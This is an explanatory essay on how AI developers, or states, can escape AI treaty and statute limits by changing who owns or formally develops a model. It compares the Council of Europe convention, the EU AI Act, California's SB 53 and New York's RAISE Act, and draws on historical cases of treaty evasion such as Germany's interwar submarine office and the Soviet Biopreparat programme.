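# Re-labelling who develops an AI model to escape treaty limits

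## Exemptions that depend on who owns an AI developer

Re-labelling means changing the formal status of the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, from private to public or the reverse, so that a limit on the work no longer applies. It is possible only where a rule treats governments and companies differently. Some AI rules already do, and a future treaty limiting AI development could too.

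Suppose a privately owned company called Calder builds AI models. It does this through training runs, the long computations that set a model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds to an input). Calder's country joins a treaty that forbids public bodies to carry out training runs above a certain size. The treaty does not apply to Calder because it is a company. A year later the ministry of science buys all the shares, and now Calder's next large run would break the treaty, although its staff, its machines, the model and any danger the model poses are the same as before. If the treaty had instead bound companies and exempted public bodies, the same sale would have freed Calder from the limit.

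Both of these treaties contain an owner-based exemption, a rule that frees an activity from a limit because of who owns, controls or sponsors the body that carries it out. A purpose-based exemption works differently: it frees an activity because of what the activity is for, such as national security, whoever carries it out. An owner-neutral rule applies to an activity in the same way whether a state or a private body carries it out. A single law can combine these. A limit might bind ministries and companies alike, which makes it owner-neutral, and still let go of anything that serves national security. (Laws also differ on who counts as a model's developer in the first place, which is a separate difficulty.)

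Treaties are agreements between states, and human rights treaties in particular began as promises about how states treat people. A treaty written in that tradition therefore tends to cover public bodies first and companies later, if at all. A state could get around such a lopsided limit by having a nominally private firm do the limited work, which can be called the outsourcing route. In Calder's case, the ministry would leave the laboratory in private hands rather than buy the shares, then pay for the model it wanted and take delivery.

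A limit that binds only private bodies probably has a different origin, since governments that are content to restrain companies may be much less willing to restrain their own armies and intelligence services. To escape such a limit, a firm takes the sponsorship route, looking for a state contract, owner or sponsor so that it can claim the state's exemption. Calder would want the ministry's backing more for the exemption than for the money.

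Calder's treaties are invented. No treaty in force caps AI capabilities, by the size of a training run or any other measure. Researchers, including a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, have drafted such treaties, but no state has signed one. A treaty on AI and human rights does exist, and its negotiators had to settle the same question of public and private coverage.

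### How the Council of Europe convention divides public from private

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union (EU). In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It is not an arms control treaty, and in paragraph 12 of the explanatory report the Council of Europe (2024) says it does not intend to regulate AI technologies as such. The treaty concerns activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so training a model of any size would not by itself put Calder in breach. The treaty is useful as a precedent because of Article 3, which sets its scope.

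The explanatory report is not a binding interpretation of the treaty. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Lund University lawyer Stoyanova (2025) nevertheless treats it as a supplementary means of interpretation under the general law of treaties, and points out that states negotiated and adopted it together with the treaty text.

Article 3(1)(a) imposes the heavier duty, requiring each party to apply the whole convention to AI activities by public authorities and by "private actors acting on their behalf". These activities span what the drafters call the lifecycle of a system, from planning and design through model building and testing to retirement. For each activity, a party must have measures on matters such as transparency, oversight, accountability and remedies.

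Paragraph 27 of the explanatory report defines a public authority as any entity of public law, at any level from the municipal to the supranational, together with any private person who exercises "prerogatives of official authority". The definition does not refer to shareholding, so a company that exists under ordinary company law is not obviously an entity of public law, even if the state is its only shareholder. If the ministry bought Calder and changed nothing else, a government lawyer could argue that Calder was still a private actor. That argument would become much weaker once the ministry began telling Calder what to build.

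That is because of paragraph 28, which deals with contractors. The full duties apply when a public authority delegates its responsibilities to a private actor or directs one to act. The drafters' examples include work under a contract with a public authority, private provision of public services, and public procurement. The simplest form of outsourcing therefore does not avoid the full duties under this treaty. A health ministry that commissions a diagnostic system from Calder has the same duties as if its own staff had written the code.

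Stoyanova finds the same approach in the general international law of state responsibility, under which a state answers for private bodies that exercise governmental authority or act on its instructions. But Stoyanova also warns that the key expressions, such as "acting on behalf" and "prerogatives of official authority", leave room for dispute. A model trained under a signed contract is easy to classify, but one that Calder trains on its own account, with a loan from a state bank and a fair idea that the ministry will buy it, is harder. Someone who wanted to use the outsourcing route under a treaty worded like this one would try to use arrangements like the second.

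Article 3(1)(b) sets much looser rules for the rest of the private sector. A party must "address risks and impacts" from private actors' AI activities in line with the convention's object and purpose. It can do this by applying the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may amend the declaration at any time.

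The explanatory report makes the second option look undemanding. Under paragraph 29 the obligation is binding, but it does not necessarily require new legislation, and administrative or even voluntary measures may be enough. In paragraph 30 the drafters add that they expect parties that hold back from full application to develop their approaches over time. In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists object that neither the treaty nor the report explains what the "other appropriate measures" might be, and that this vagueness makes the law hard to predict. Stoyanova agrees that the two options are hard to tell apart, but argues that the convention still places positive obligations on states to regulate private actors. These readings are compatible. A state that did nothing about private AI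 would breach the treaty, yet a company in Calder's position could not tell from the text what its government had to require of it.

In early declarations, Norway said it would apply the convention's full principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. Once the convention applied in both countries, a change of owner would make little difference to Calder in Norway but could matter a good deal in Ukraine, depending on the measures Ukraine adopted.

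### The dispute over private companies

Stoyanova documents that the first drafts, the "Zero Draft" of June 2022 and its revision of early 2023, applied to the design, development and use of AI systems by public and private actors alike. The negotiating committee removed this owner-neutral rule in the Consolidated Working Draft of July 2023, and later drafts did not restore it.

Who pushed for the change is harder to establish, because the drafting group met in confidence. The committee's secretariat told Stoyanova in April 2025 that individual states' positions were not open to the public. Babická and Giacomin rely on media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel were among the states that wanted to exclude the private sector and confine the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them. This evidence is second-hand, but it is consistent with how the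 text changed.

Lobbying on the American side is easier to trace. The US trade association SIIA and two other industry groups wrote to Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, urging him not to support binding requirements for the private sector. They argued that giving up regulatory authority to an unelected European body could undermine American leadership in AI. They were responding to a letter from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, which had asked for the opposite. SIIA reproduced a news item about its letter, *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*, but the headline reverses the groups' position, since they wanted companies left out.

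The industry groups reportedly based their argument on who should regulate American companies, not on any claim that a company's AI system is safer than a ministry's. This suggests that a treaty on dangerous capabilities could also distinguish between developers by ownership for reasons unrelated to risk. The convention's final wording looks like a compromise in which companies are covered, but each party decides how firmly to hold them to it.

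### Exclusions for security, research and defence

The remaining paragraphs of Article 3 take activities out of the convention, and here the owner drops out of the picture.

Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests. According to paragraph 32 of the explanatory report, this holds "regardless of the type of entities carrying out the corresponding activities". The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, so an intelligence agency and a privately owned Calder working on the same surveillance system get the same exemption. The activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions and processes. The exemption covers only the security purpose. If Calder's system serves both an intelligence service and a chain of hospitals, the convention still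 applies to the hospital use. It also applies to ordinary police work, unless national security is at stake.

Combined with the contractor rule, this exemption has the odd result that the convention fully covers Calder when it works on behalf of the health ministry, but the state may exclude all of Calder's work on behalf of the intelligence service. The contractor rule stops a state from escaping its existing duties by hiring a firm, but does not create new ones.

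Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption depends on the stage of the work, and applies equally to universities, ministries and companies, and to military and medical research. The drafters add in paragraph 34 that a system which later comes into use should in principle comply, including in its design and development, so the convention can apply to earlier choices once the system is released. Babická and Giacomin think that is too late, because it allows people to build a non-compliant system before anyone checks it. They also note that the original version of the treaty covered design and development.

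The exclusion is at least defensible in a human rights treaty, because a system that nobody uses will seldom violate anyone's rights. It would nearly defeat the purpose of a treaty on capabilities. A training run takes place before the model is available to anyone, so excluding unreleased systems would exempt the activity that the treaty was meant to limit. Calder could qualify without changing its owner or its purpose, as long as it did not release the model.

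Article 3(4), the shortest and widest of the exemptions, excludes matters relating to national defence from the convention's scope. Unlike the national security clause, which lets each party leave activities out under certain conditions, it applies automatically and without conditions. According to paragraph 36, the wording comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps national defence out of the organisation's remit, and other international law continues to apply to military AI. Babická and Giacomin find this unconvincing. They argue that the rights the organisation protects still apply in matters of defence, even if it has no say over weapons or alliances. They also worry that technology often begins in a military setting and later finds civilian uses. By their account, the European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion of systems developed exclusively for national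 security and defence, in line with the EU's own AI law.

### Where the convention stands, and the EU's own exemption

Only the EU has ratified so far. *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026) gave the member states' approval on 21 April 2026, and the Council of Europe (2026) recorded the ratification on 15 May, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova.

The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed one ratification and 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The EU does not count as a member state, and under the EU Council's decision only the Union, not its 27 members, is to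 become a party. Unless that arrangement changes, the three member-state ratifications will have to come from countries outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

When it ratified the treaty, the EU declared that it would apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI in full to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union. It will do so through the EU AI Act, its general law on AI, adopted in 2024. The declaration largely closes the gap that the negotiators left in Article 3(1)(b). However, it covers only sale, supply and use, and a private laboratory that trained a model and kept it in-house would not clearly be doing any of these.

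According to Stoyanova, the convention puts its duties on states and reaches companies only through them, whereas the AI Act directly regulates public and private providers and deployers of AI systems. On the whole, the Act therefore treats developers the same regardless of who owns them. A ministry that develops a system and puts it into service is a provider, as a company would be.

The act's exemption for security work, in Article 2(3), depends on purpose. The act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of the European Union restates the national security part of this rule in its decision on the convention, and keeps the qualification that it applies regardless of the type of entity carrying out the activities. A state arsenal and a private contractor are therefore in the same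 position, and the scope of Article 2(3) would not change if the ministry bought Calder or sold it again.

The word "exclusively" makes the AI Act's exemption narrower than the convention's. The convention's national security clause covers activities to the extent that they are "related to" security, while the AI Act exempts a system only if security is its sole purpose. If Calder sells one system to both the army and commercial banks, the act still applies to that system. To qualify for the exemption, Calder would have to make a separate military version or stop selling to the banks.

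A purpose test is better than an ownership test in one respect, because a firm cannot pass it by changing who owns its shares. But an ordinary company has no national security of its own to protect. It gets that purpose from a government, usually through an order or a contract. Its path to a purpose-based exemption then closely resembles the sponsorship route, except that the work itself has to serve the state's purpose and a government's nominal backing would not be enough.

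### The White House Accord

The convention focuses more on public bodies, while a 2026 American agreement focuses more on companies. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, companies are to have internal safety controls, an oversight team and external audits, with continuous monitoring of models during training and deployment for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.

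Although the president signed the accord, all of these reported commitments apply only to the companies and concern their internal conduct. None covers models that a federal department might train for itself, and Mahmood complains in an opinion column that the accord leaves out autonomous weapons altogether. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an invitation to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

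The accord creates no legally binding rules, even for its signatories, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, and it sets no caps. A signatory that passed into federal ownership would therefore escape no legal duty under it. The accord is useful mainly as an example of a company-only arrangement that a government helped to write. A separate executive order that day told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI in official documents and communications, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

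## Who counts as the developer of a model

Calder has so far done all its own work, so only its ownership mattered. In practice, several organizations can share the work of developing a model, and a rule that binds "the developer" then needs a test for which of them it means.

Several organizations may be involved in developing a model. One pays for it, one owns the chips (perhaps a cloud company that rents them out), and one employs the researchers who choose the data and write the code. One of these organizations starts the large training run that gives the model its general abilities. A different one may do the later training, such as fine-tuning on narrower material or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Training produces a file of parameters, or weights, and whoever holds the file can copy, alter or delete the model. The model is then released, possibly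 under the name of a company that did none of this work.

Each of these functions brings some control over the model, but none of them obviously makes a body its developer. A funder can cancel the project without understanding it. The chip owner may not know what its customer is training, and the researchers who do know may have no say over release. Lawmakers have to choose which function counts, and they tend to choose based on the risk that worries them. Those writing a product safety law would naturally choose the seller, while those who fear accidents inside a laboratory will prefer whoever ran the training. The choice matters for re-labelling because a contract can move most of these functions from one body to another. A firm that cannot change its owner may still be able to transfer the one function that its legal duties depend on.

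### California's training test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, imposes transparency duties on the makers of very large models but does not cap what they may build. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run. The definition does not depend on who paid for the training, who owned the chips or whose name is on the product.

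The word "initiated" makes the duties apply as soon as the run starts, since the person need only intend to use that much computing power. It may also make them apply to more people. The statute does not define the word, so if a ministry orders a run and Calder's engineers type the command, either could claim or deny having initiated it.

The 10^26 FLOP threshold covers the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Calder therefore could not stay under the threshold by stopping at 9 x 10^25 FLOP and calling the rest of the training a new project.

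Who counts as the developer is less clear if an unconnected laboratory takes Calder's weights and adds 3 x 10^25 FLOP. The total for the finished model is 1.2 x 10^26, above the threshold, but the definition also requires that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross it, and neither laboratory has. A regulator could reply that the original run counts as the second laboratory's own, because the statute includes that run in the total. The wording supports either reading, and two firms that wanted to avoid the law would argue that neither of them meets the definition.

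SB 53 applies its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework and sending the state summaries of risks from internal use, only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. A rich parent company therefore gains little by moving its training into a small subsidiary. However, the total doesn't include the revenue of an investor that supplies most of the money without gaining control, and the statute doesn't define "control".

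### New York's exemptions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses nearly the same test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final text on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state began registering developers in November and a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027.

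The threshold, the revenue line and the affiliate rule match California's. The important difference is in the word "person", which SB 53 leaves out of its list of definitions. In the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the final text, a person is an individual, a company, a corporation or one of several other private forms, "or any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". Only a person can be a frontier developer. A government agency that trained a model of 10^27 FLOP in Albany would not be one. This is an owner-based exemption, although it appears among the definitions and not in the list of exceptions. (Both states also leave lawful federal activity out of their definition of catastrophic risk, but that does not affect who the developer is.)

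If the ministry bought Calder and left it as a company, Calder would probably remain a person, because the list includes "company" and "corporation" without mentioning shareholders. But "any other nongovernmental organization" implies that everything earlier in the list is nongovernmental too, and Calder's lawyers would certainly argue that. A court may have to settle the point.

In New York, the phrase "acting in concert" appears to make two firms that agree to split a training run count as a single person, with a single total. An agency and a firm that split a run do not clearly count as one, because the agency is not a person and so cannot be part of a "group of persons". The affiliate rule has the same weakness, because a government that takes control of Calder is not a person and adds no revenue to Calder's total.

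Section 1426 contains the act's explicit exceptions. The act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in New York State "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. It also does not apply to the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed computing venture for research, or to its associated institute. SB 53 has no academic exception, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out.

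The college exception covers both public and private universities, but only for academic research. A university that sold a chatbot service would have trouble describing the sales as academic research. Empire AI's exception has no such condition, so the act does not apply to the consortium, whatever it trains or why. A firm that only rented time on the consortium's machines to train its own model would still be the developer. If the firm instead supplied ideas and staff while the consortium started and ran the training, the firm could fairly argue that Empire AI was the developer.

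### The transfer clause that New York dropped

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 addressed part of this problem with a deeming clause, which treats someone as the developer when stated facts hold, whatever the label. If a person transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, to another person and kept none of those rights, the recipient became the "large developer" from then on. An early New York State Senate print of the bill contains the full wording, and Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* describes the same rule in the bill as passed.

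Baker McKenzie discusses the clause alongside the college exception, where it would have been most useful. Without the clause, a university could train a model as exempt research and sell it outright to Calder, which would then own a frontier model it had not trained. Under the clause, Calder took on the duties along with the rights.

The clause was still fairly weak. It applied only to full transfers, so a university could avoid it by keeping one right for itself in the contract. A sale to a ministry did not shift the duties either, because "person" in the early print already meant a nongovernmental body.

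Senate Bill 8828 removed the clause when it repealed the whole 2025 article, and no provision in the replacement makes the recipient of a model its developer. The new article does require a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands. If the developer is privately held, the statement must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or has held one in the past five years. These lists would help an official looking for re-labelling, but they do not turn a buyer into a developer. A university that sold its model might have to produce a transparency report for the sale, since selling is hardly academic research. Calder would have no obligations, even with the weights on its own servers, as long as it did no large-scale training of its own.

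The clause may have been removed simply because the text around it was. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's law replaced all of it, and the compromise replaced much of it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her published complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", a general objection that does not specifically concern transfers.

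Two other changes affect who counts. The 2025 bill covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The final definition counts only the computing that goes into a model and its predecessors, so a distilled copy can fall below the threshold. The 2025 bill also set the threshold for a large developer at $100 million of spending on computing. The early print valued that computing at market prices, so a laboratory that trained on free government chips would have counted as large. Under the final revenue test, it stays small as long as it and its affiliates have little revenue. The attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large developers.

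### The EU's market test

In the EU AI Act, the responsible body is the "provider". Under Article 3(3), the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. The definition includes public bodies, so a government agency can't avoid it as one can in New York.

The European Commission (2025) applied this definition to several arrangements in its guidelines on general-purpose models. A body that commissions a model from another and then places it on the market is the provider. When several organisations build a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but its *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission has had the power to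 fine providers since 2 August 2026.

The commissioning rule works much like the Council of Europe convention's rule on contractors. A ministry that hires Calder and then markets the result is the provider. There is a provider only if someone puts the model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission also counts internal use as putting a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. For anyone who plans to sell a model, the act also applies during training. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to a class with "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the training run will cross that threshold, even if the run is unfinished. But a laboratory that only studied its model would probably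 not be a provider.

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains a separate rule, Article 25(1), which can pass a provider's obligations to a distributor, importer or deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system or substantially modifies it. AI systems are the finished tools that companies build on models, and those the act classes as high-risk include software for recruitment or law enforcement. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses until 2 December 2027. Rebadging a general-purpose model that is already on sale seems to fall outside Article 25, and the original supplier would remain the model's provider.

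The Commission uses computing power as a rough guide to whether a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. It does if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. Training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new provider, however large it is. In doubtful cases, such as a customer who fine-tunes a model through an online interface, the Commission considers who controls the weights.

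### One training run under each test

Suppose a public research institute, which is a government agency, orders a model from Calder. Calder's researchers design it and start a run of 2 x 10^26 FLOP on chips rented from a cloud company. The institute pays the $250 million computing cost. Calder then hands over the weights and all rights, and the institute sells access under its own name in California, New York and the EU. Later a software firm licenses the weights, trains the model for a further 10^25 FLOP and sells its own version in Europe.

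| Test | Developer on these facts | Change of contract that alters the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Calder, which trained the model. Perhaps the institute too, if ordering a run initiates it and an agency is a "person" | The institute hires the researchers, rents the chips and starts the run itself. Calder drops out |
| RAISE Act, final text | Calder alone | The institute takes over the staff, the chips and the run, as above. Nobody is the developer |
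| RAISE bill of 2025 | Calder, because a transfer to an agency does not trigger the deeming clause | Calder assigns all its rights to a private company, which becomes the developer |
| EU AI Act, original model | The institute, which had the model developed and sells it under its own name | Calder keeps the model and sells it under its own name, with the institute as a customer. Calder is the provider |
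| EU guideline, modified model | The software firm is not a provider, since 10^25 is less than a third of 2 x 10^26 (about 6.7 x 10^25) | The licence hides the size of the original run and the firm cannot estimate it. The limit falls to about 3.3 x 10^24, and the firm becomes a provider |

The New York result is the most troubling. If the institute takes over the staff and starts the run, a frontier model is on sale in the state with no developer responsible for it, even though the people, chips and risks could all be the same as before. The change would make no difference in Europe, because the institute was already the provider there. A contract that avoids one law can leave a firm's position under another unchanged, which offers some protection as long as the model is sold in several places.

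Smaller contract terms can also affect Calder's obligations. In California, handing the weights to the institute would count as deployment and require Calder to publish a transparency report, unless the main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model. A long "evaluation period" in the contract might therefore delay the report. With revenue of $300 million, Calder is not a large developer in either state. But if the cloud company took control of Calder in return for computing time, the cloud company's revenue would count too and could easily put Calder over the $500 million threshold.

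The cloud company is not the developer in any row of the table. It owns the machines and could have estimated the run's size and stopped it, but renting out chips does not count as training a model under California or New York law, or as placing one on the market under European law.

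## States that route limited work through private firms

Suppose Calder's country has joined the treaty that binds only public bodies, and the ministry of science wants a model above the limit. The ministry closes its own project and lays off the researchers. Calder hires most of them, raises money from private investors and starts the training run in its own name. A year later Calder has a model that the ministry could not lawfully have trained, and the ministry needs only a way to use it.

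The simplest way is to buy it, either as a copy of the weights or as a subscription. Regulation can achieve much the same without a payment. A government might grant Calder a permit for a new data centre on condition that the security services get access to whatever Calder trains there. Informal influence leaves the least paper. A former minister joins Calder's board, officials mention what sort of model would be useful, and everybody understands that a helpful company will do well when the next permits come up. (How much of this a court would hold against the government depends on international rules for attributing private conduct to states.)

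When a state routes limited work through a private firm, work that would break the treaty in a ministry's laboratory may become lawful. Or it may still break the treaty and only be harder to detect. One way to tell is to ask whether the work would still be lawful if every contract, payment and set of minutes were made public. If so, the state has gained an exemption, which treaty drafters can close with better wording. If not, the state is hiding a breach, and finding it takes inspectors and informants.

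States have hidden or shifted treaty-limited work in this way before, but the best-known cases are imperfect examples of outsourcing to private firms.

### The submarine office in The Hague

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles took away Germany's submarines. Article 191, reproduced in the US State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, prohibited "the construction or acquisition of any submarine, even for commercial purposes" in Germany. The ban would have applied to a private shipyard in Kiel building a cargo submarine for a private customer, just as it did to the navy, but it covered only what happened in Germany.

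*Die deutschen Uboot-Konstruktionsbüros* (Rössler, 1997), a history of Germany's submarine design offices, reports that the German navy and the shipyards had closed all of these offices by the middle of 1919. The Allies interpreted the ban on building submarines as covering design too. In July 1919 a former naval officer, Ulrich Blum, suggested to the arms company Krupp that its Kiel shipyard, Germaniawerft, could draw up submarine plans and sell them abroad through middlemen. Krupp was not interested for the time being, but it kept its submarine designers on.

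An Argentine plan to build ten submarines to German designs revived the idea. The plan came to nothing, but the German naval command asked Germaniawerft and two other shipyards, AG Weser and Vulcan, to form a joint firm, which they did in July 1922. To get round the treaty, they gave it a Dutch name, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (engineering office for shipbuilding, or IvS), and planned to register it in the Netherlands. The Dutch government refused to register a firm with German managers, so the designers could not move to The Hague until the summer of 1925, after a local lawyer had registered the firm in his own name.

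The navy paid IvS 1 million Reichsmarks from a secret fund towards IvS's first large order, two submarines to be built in the Netherlands for Turkey. The navy held its stake in IvS through Mentor Bilanz, a Berlin front company run by a former submarine commander that supposedly offered bookkeeping and financial advice. Rössler gives Mentor's stake as 28% and that of each of the three shipyards as 24%, so the navy was the largest shareholder but well short of a majority.

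In return, the German navy got designs and practice. *The Lohmann Affair*, a historical article released by the US Central Intelligence Agency, describes how two German naval captains arranged in 1926 for a shipyard in Cadiz, Spain, to build a submarine that IvS had designed. The project trained German technicians and gave the navy a prototype. Until 1933 or 1934, IvS also drew up the detailed plans for the submarines Germany later used to rebuild its fleet.

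Part of the arrangement might have survived if the whole file had been published in 1926. Article 191 banned building or acquiring submarines in Germany, and a lawyer could have argued that this wording didn't cover a Dutch-registered company designing boats in The Hague for Turkey. The navy's hidden stake and its plans for wartime use were much harder to defend, so the navy relied on keeping them secret. The navy also couldn't have bought the boat from Cadiz, because Article 190 forbade Germany to acquire warships from anywhere, except as permitted replacements. Private ownership mattered less than location and secrecy, since the rule took no account of who owned the firm. The shipyards contributed the staff and a plausible commercial reason for the firm to exist.

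That argument did not apply to the navy's design work in Berlin. In 1927 the navy set up a technical department inside Mentor Bilanz to design another submarine in direct contact with the naval command. After Mentor was dissolved in 1928, the designers moved to a new front company, Igewit, on one floor of an office building shared with other businesses. If the Allies were right that design counted as construction, this work breached the treaty because it was done in Germany, and Igewit only concealed the breach.

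The treaty violations came to light slowly and in pieces. Captain Walther Lohmann, who controlled the navy's hidden funds, had also put money into a film company and a scheme to sell bacon to the British. In August 1927 Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, exposed the film subsidies with help from a disgruntled former director. The CIA account suggests that Wenkel did not know about the treaty violations. The cabinet pressured the newspaper and retired Lohmann without a court-martial, partly because it feared what a trial might reveal. A Communist deputy correctly told parliament that Lohmann had been involved in submarine production in Spain, but he mixed this with such wild accusations that the mainstream press ignored it. The British and French governments probably chose to overlook the affair. Spending on the illegal projects then rose from $1.7 million in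 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933.

A *New York Times* report later linked IvS to the navy and hurt the firm's business. In December 1934 the navy decided to hand its shares to the shipyards, and it set 16 March 1935 as the official end of the relationship. That month Germany openly introduced conscription. *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (Schuessler, 1937), a secret history for the naval high command, records that the navy no longer needed its "external camouflage" once Hitler had declared Germany free of the military limits. By June, Britain had agreed to a German submarine fleet with up to 45% of the tonnage of its own.

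### Biopreparat and the civilian label

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the year it opened for signature. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), says that Article I commits states never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such weapons. Article IV, as quoted in NTI's *BTWC Text*, requires each state to prohibit and prevent these activities "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". This duty applies whether a ministry, a university or a company does the work.

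The Soviet leadership moved much of its biological weapons programme into Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that the Politburo formed and funded in 1973 and 1974 (Davis 1999, *Nuclear blindness*). At its height, Biopreparat oversaw 52 sites and probably employed at least 50,000 people. The defence ministry's own biological weapons facilities employed perhaps another 15,000. Biopreparat did some real civilian biotechnology, but this never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. A general ran the organisation, and it ultimately answered to the Ministry of Defence and other state bodies.

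Biopreparat is only a partial precedent for handing work to a company, because its label changed from military to civilian and it was not a private firm. The civilian label was useful because the convention allows work on dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. Weapons work uses much of the same equipment, so a visitor who saw a large fermenter in a pharmaceutical plant could not tell from the fermenter alone what the staff meant to grow.

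Iraq later used similar cover. Its biological weapons programme began in an ostensibly civilian trade and industry organisation. In the late 1980s, it equipped a factory for anthrax and botulinum toxin partly with machinery from nominally civilian vaccine plants.

Biopreparat's weapons work was unlawful whether or not it was exposed, so the arrangement depended entirely on secrecy. But concealment was probably not the only reason for using civilians. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes a secret decree of 1928, more than 40 years before the convention, that set up offensive and defensive programmes under the military. It also describes an order for the civilian health commissariat, which had a network of at least 35 research institutions, to coordinate and carry out military tasks. In the early 1970s, Soviet bioscientists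 also saw military work as a way to bring genetic engineering into a field that had fallen behind. Davis still regards concealment as Biopreparat's main purpose, and the evidence supports him. Even so, a treaty rule that required proof of intent to evade would be hard to enforce, because a government can nearly always point to another reason for giving work to outsiders.

The outside world learned about Biopreparat from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989, and a British and American team made a secret first visit to the facilities in January 1991. Kanadjan Alibekov, a former senior deputy director, defected in 1992. That year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted that the programme had violated the convention, but later officials returned to denying it. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances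 to know about the highest-level decisions on biological weapons, so the division between civilian and military work kept secrets from insiders as well as foreigners.

Negotiators later tried to add a system of declarations to the convention but never completed an agreement. A draft text in a United Nations document would have required states to declare relevant facilities "regardless of the form of their ownership or control".

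### Detainee flights on civil aircraft

Aviation law is closer to Calder's situation because it does treat state and civil aircraft differently. Article 3 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, bars state aircraft from flying over or landing in another country without that country's authorisation. Article 5 allows civil aircraft on non-scheduled flights to cross a country's territory, or stop there for purposes such as refuelling, without asking in advance. A government that wants to move people discreetly therefore has a reason to make its aircraft look civil.

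After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA secretly moved terrorism suspects between countries on nominally private aircraft, some owned by shell companies and others supplied by ordinary charter firms. In a February 2007 resolution, the European Parliament counted at least 1,245 CIA-operated flights that entered European airspace or stopped at European airports between the end of 2001 and the end of 2005. It added that not all of them carried detainees.

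Journalists pieced the system together from flight records and the notes of plane spotters, hobbyists who write down aircraft registration numbers. In 2004 a Swedish television programme traced the aircraft that American agents had used to fly two Egyptians out of Stockholm in December 2001. President George W. Bush acknowledged the CIA's secret detention programme in September 2006.

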